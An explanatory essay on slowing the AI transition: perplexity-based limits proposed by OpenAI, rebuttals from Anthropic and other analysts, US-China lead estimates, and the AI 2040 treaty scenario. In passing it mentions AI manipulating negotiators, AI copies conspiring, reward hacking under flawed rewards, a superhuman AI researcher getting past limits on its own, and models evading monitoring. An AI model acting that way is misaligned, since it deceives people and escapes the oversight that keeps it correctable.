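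So far, AI has sped up research more than coordination. It has roughly doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, while lawmaking and diplomacy still move at human speed. AI is gaining some coordination skills before others. It is already very persuasive and forecasts about as well as the best people. Without reliable ways to check claims, persuasive AI could make agreements harder, because each side would have more reason to suspect that the other's AI was manipulating it. AI that is good at coordination could also help firms fix prices or help copies of an AI system conspire.

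The order in which machines replace civilian workers and security forces may affect human leverage as much as the length of the transition does. If machines replace office and factory workers first, the police and soldiers are still people with unemployed relatives, and they may refuse to act against a crowd. If machines replace soldiers first, a ruler can break a strike even while the economy needs the strikers. A country could therefore lose much of the benefit of a long economic transition by automating its security forces early.

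### Slowing the transition on purpose

In the autumn of 2026, the leading companies began to discuss limits on how fast their own AI improves. *People must remain in control of the future*, a proposal that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI made on 30 November, calls for limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Developers could raise these limits as safety methods and human abilities improve, but a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. The criterion for the first limit would be whether people can still monitor the AI. OpenAI wrote that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, even though this put it at a real competitive disadvantage and it did not know whether other laboratories applied similar standards.

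The suggested yardstick is *perplexity*, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen:

log(perplexity) = −(average of log p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each word or fragment that actually came next. A perplexity of 2 means the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice between two equally likely words. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay by the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, puts the logarithm of perplexity at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for the newest models. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell only from about 2.7 to 2.2 while AI went from fluent conversation to original mathematics. Pachocki thinks the measure will stay informative after today's benchmarks become too easy.

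Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki's essay on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work on shared measures, but he saw serious drawbacks in using this one as a limit. It describes a model after *pretraining*, in which the model learns to predict text, and ignores *reinforcement learning*, in which the model then practises tasks for rewards. The table gives his figures for OpenAI's models, as IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports them. *Loss* is the logarithm of perplexity, and the score is an index of capability.

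| Model | Loss after pretraining | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Kaplan also warned that the limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, and flawed rewards can teach AI to maximize its score or pursue the wrong goals.

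Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, add that companies could cheat by raising a model's perplexity without making it less capable. For example, a model that never produces the letter Z gives it a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite. An auditor would catch that, but there may be subtler tricks. They also worry about *overhang*, the progress that builds up unused behind a limit. Companies would keep discovering better methods, and a company that broke the agreement could then use them all at once. They think further training may already be enough to turn an existing pretrained model into a superhuman AI researcher, which could probably get past the limit by itself.

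They would still welcome the limit as a start, provided that a reasonable third party enforced it. An overhang does harm only if the faster progress later outweighs the time people gained. Companies could also lift the limit gradually. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, would pay at least as much attention to AI's share of the work of building new models, and to whether people are getting better at monitoring AI.

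The proposals also slow different parts of the transition. Holding models back from the public delays the change outside the laboratories but doesn't slow AI research inside them, so it widens the gap between the two. Under one of Kaplan's alternatives, a company would wait before using a new model internally to help build its successor. This would slow the feedback that would make a transition short, while the rest of the economy could go on using AI that people already understand. He also suggests stationing outside auditors in the companies, measuring how much AI speeds up their research and testing whether models can evade monitoring.

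#### How long could a slowdown last?

Dario Amodei has argued that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. If they slow down more, unrestrained Chinese projects will pass them. *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* reports that when Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese AI is six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if Chinese companies could not follow American work so closely. If that is right, a US slowdown would also slow Chinese AI, so the United States could slow down for longer than its current lead suggests. The slowdown might still last no more than a year or two, which would be very valuable in a three-year transition but would matter little in a thirty-year one.

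A much longer delay probably needs an agreement between the United States and China. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes one in detail and presents it as a recommendation, not a forecast. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without an agreement, but the two governments agree to ban runaway self-improvement and to verify that both comply. They delay superintelligence until 2040 and use the time to work on alignment and to keep power from concentrating.

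In an August interview with Lawfare, Kokotajlo ranked the dangers the plan addresses: loss of control, then concentration of power, a third world war, job loss, and terrorists with biological weapons. He regretted that almost nothing important happens in the scenario before the deal with China. He now thinks serious domestic regulation should come first, because it may be easier to achieve and would make a deal more likely. He was encouraged that about 1,000 employees of AI companies had signed a petition for governments to be able to slow AI development.

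A slower route to superintelligence would not keep people in work. In *AI 2040*, only 8% of Americans have paid jobs by the mid-2030s, several years before superintelligence arrives. The economy no longer needs most human labour by then, and people stay in control through the treaty and the governments that enforce it. Those governments would have to keep answering to citizens whose work they no longer needed, and both countries would have to honour the treaty for years, even though breaking it might bring an enormous advantage.
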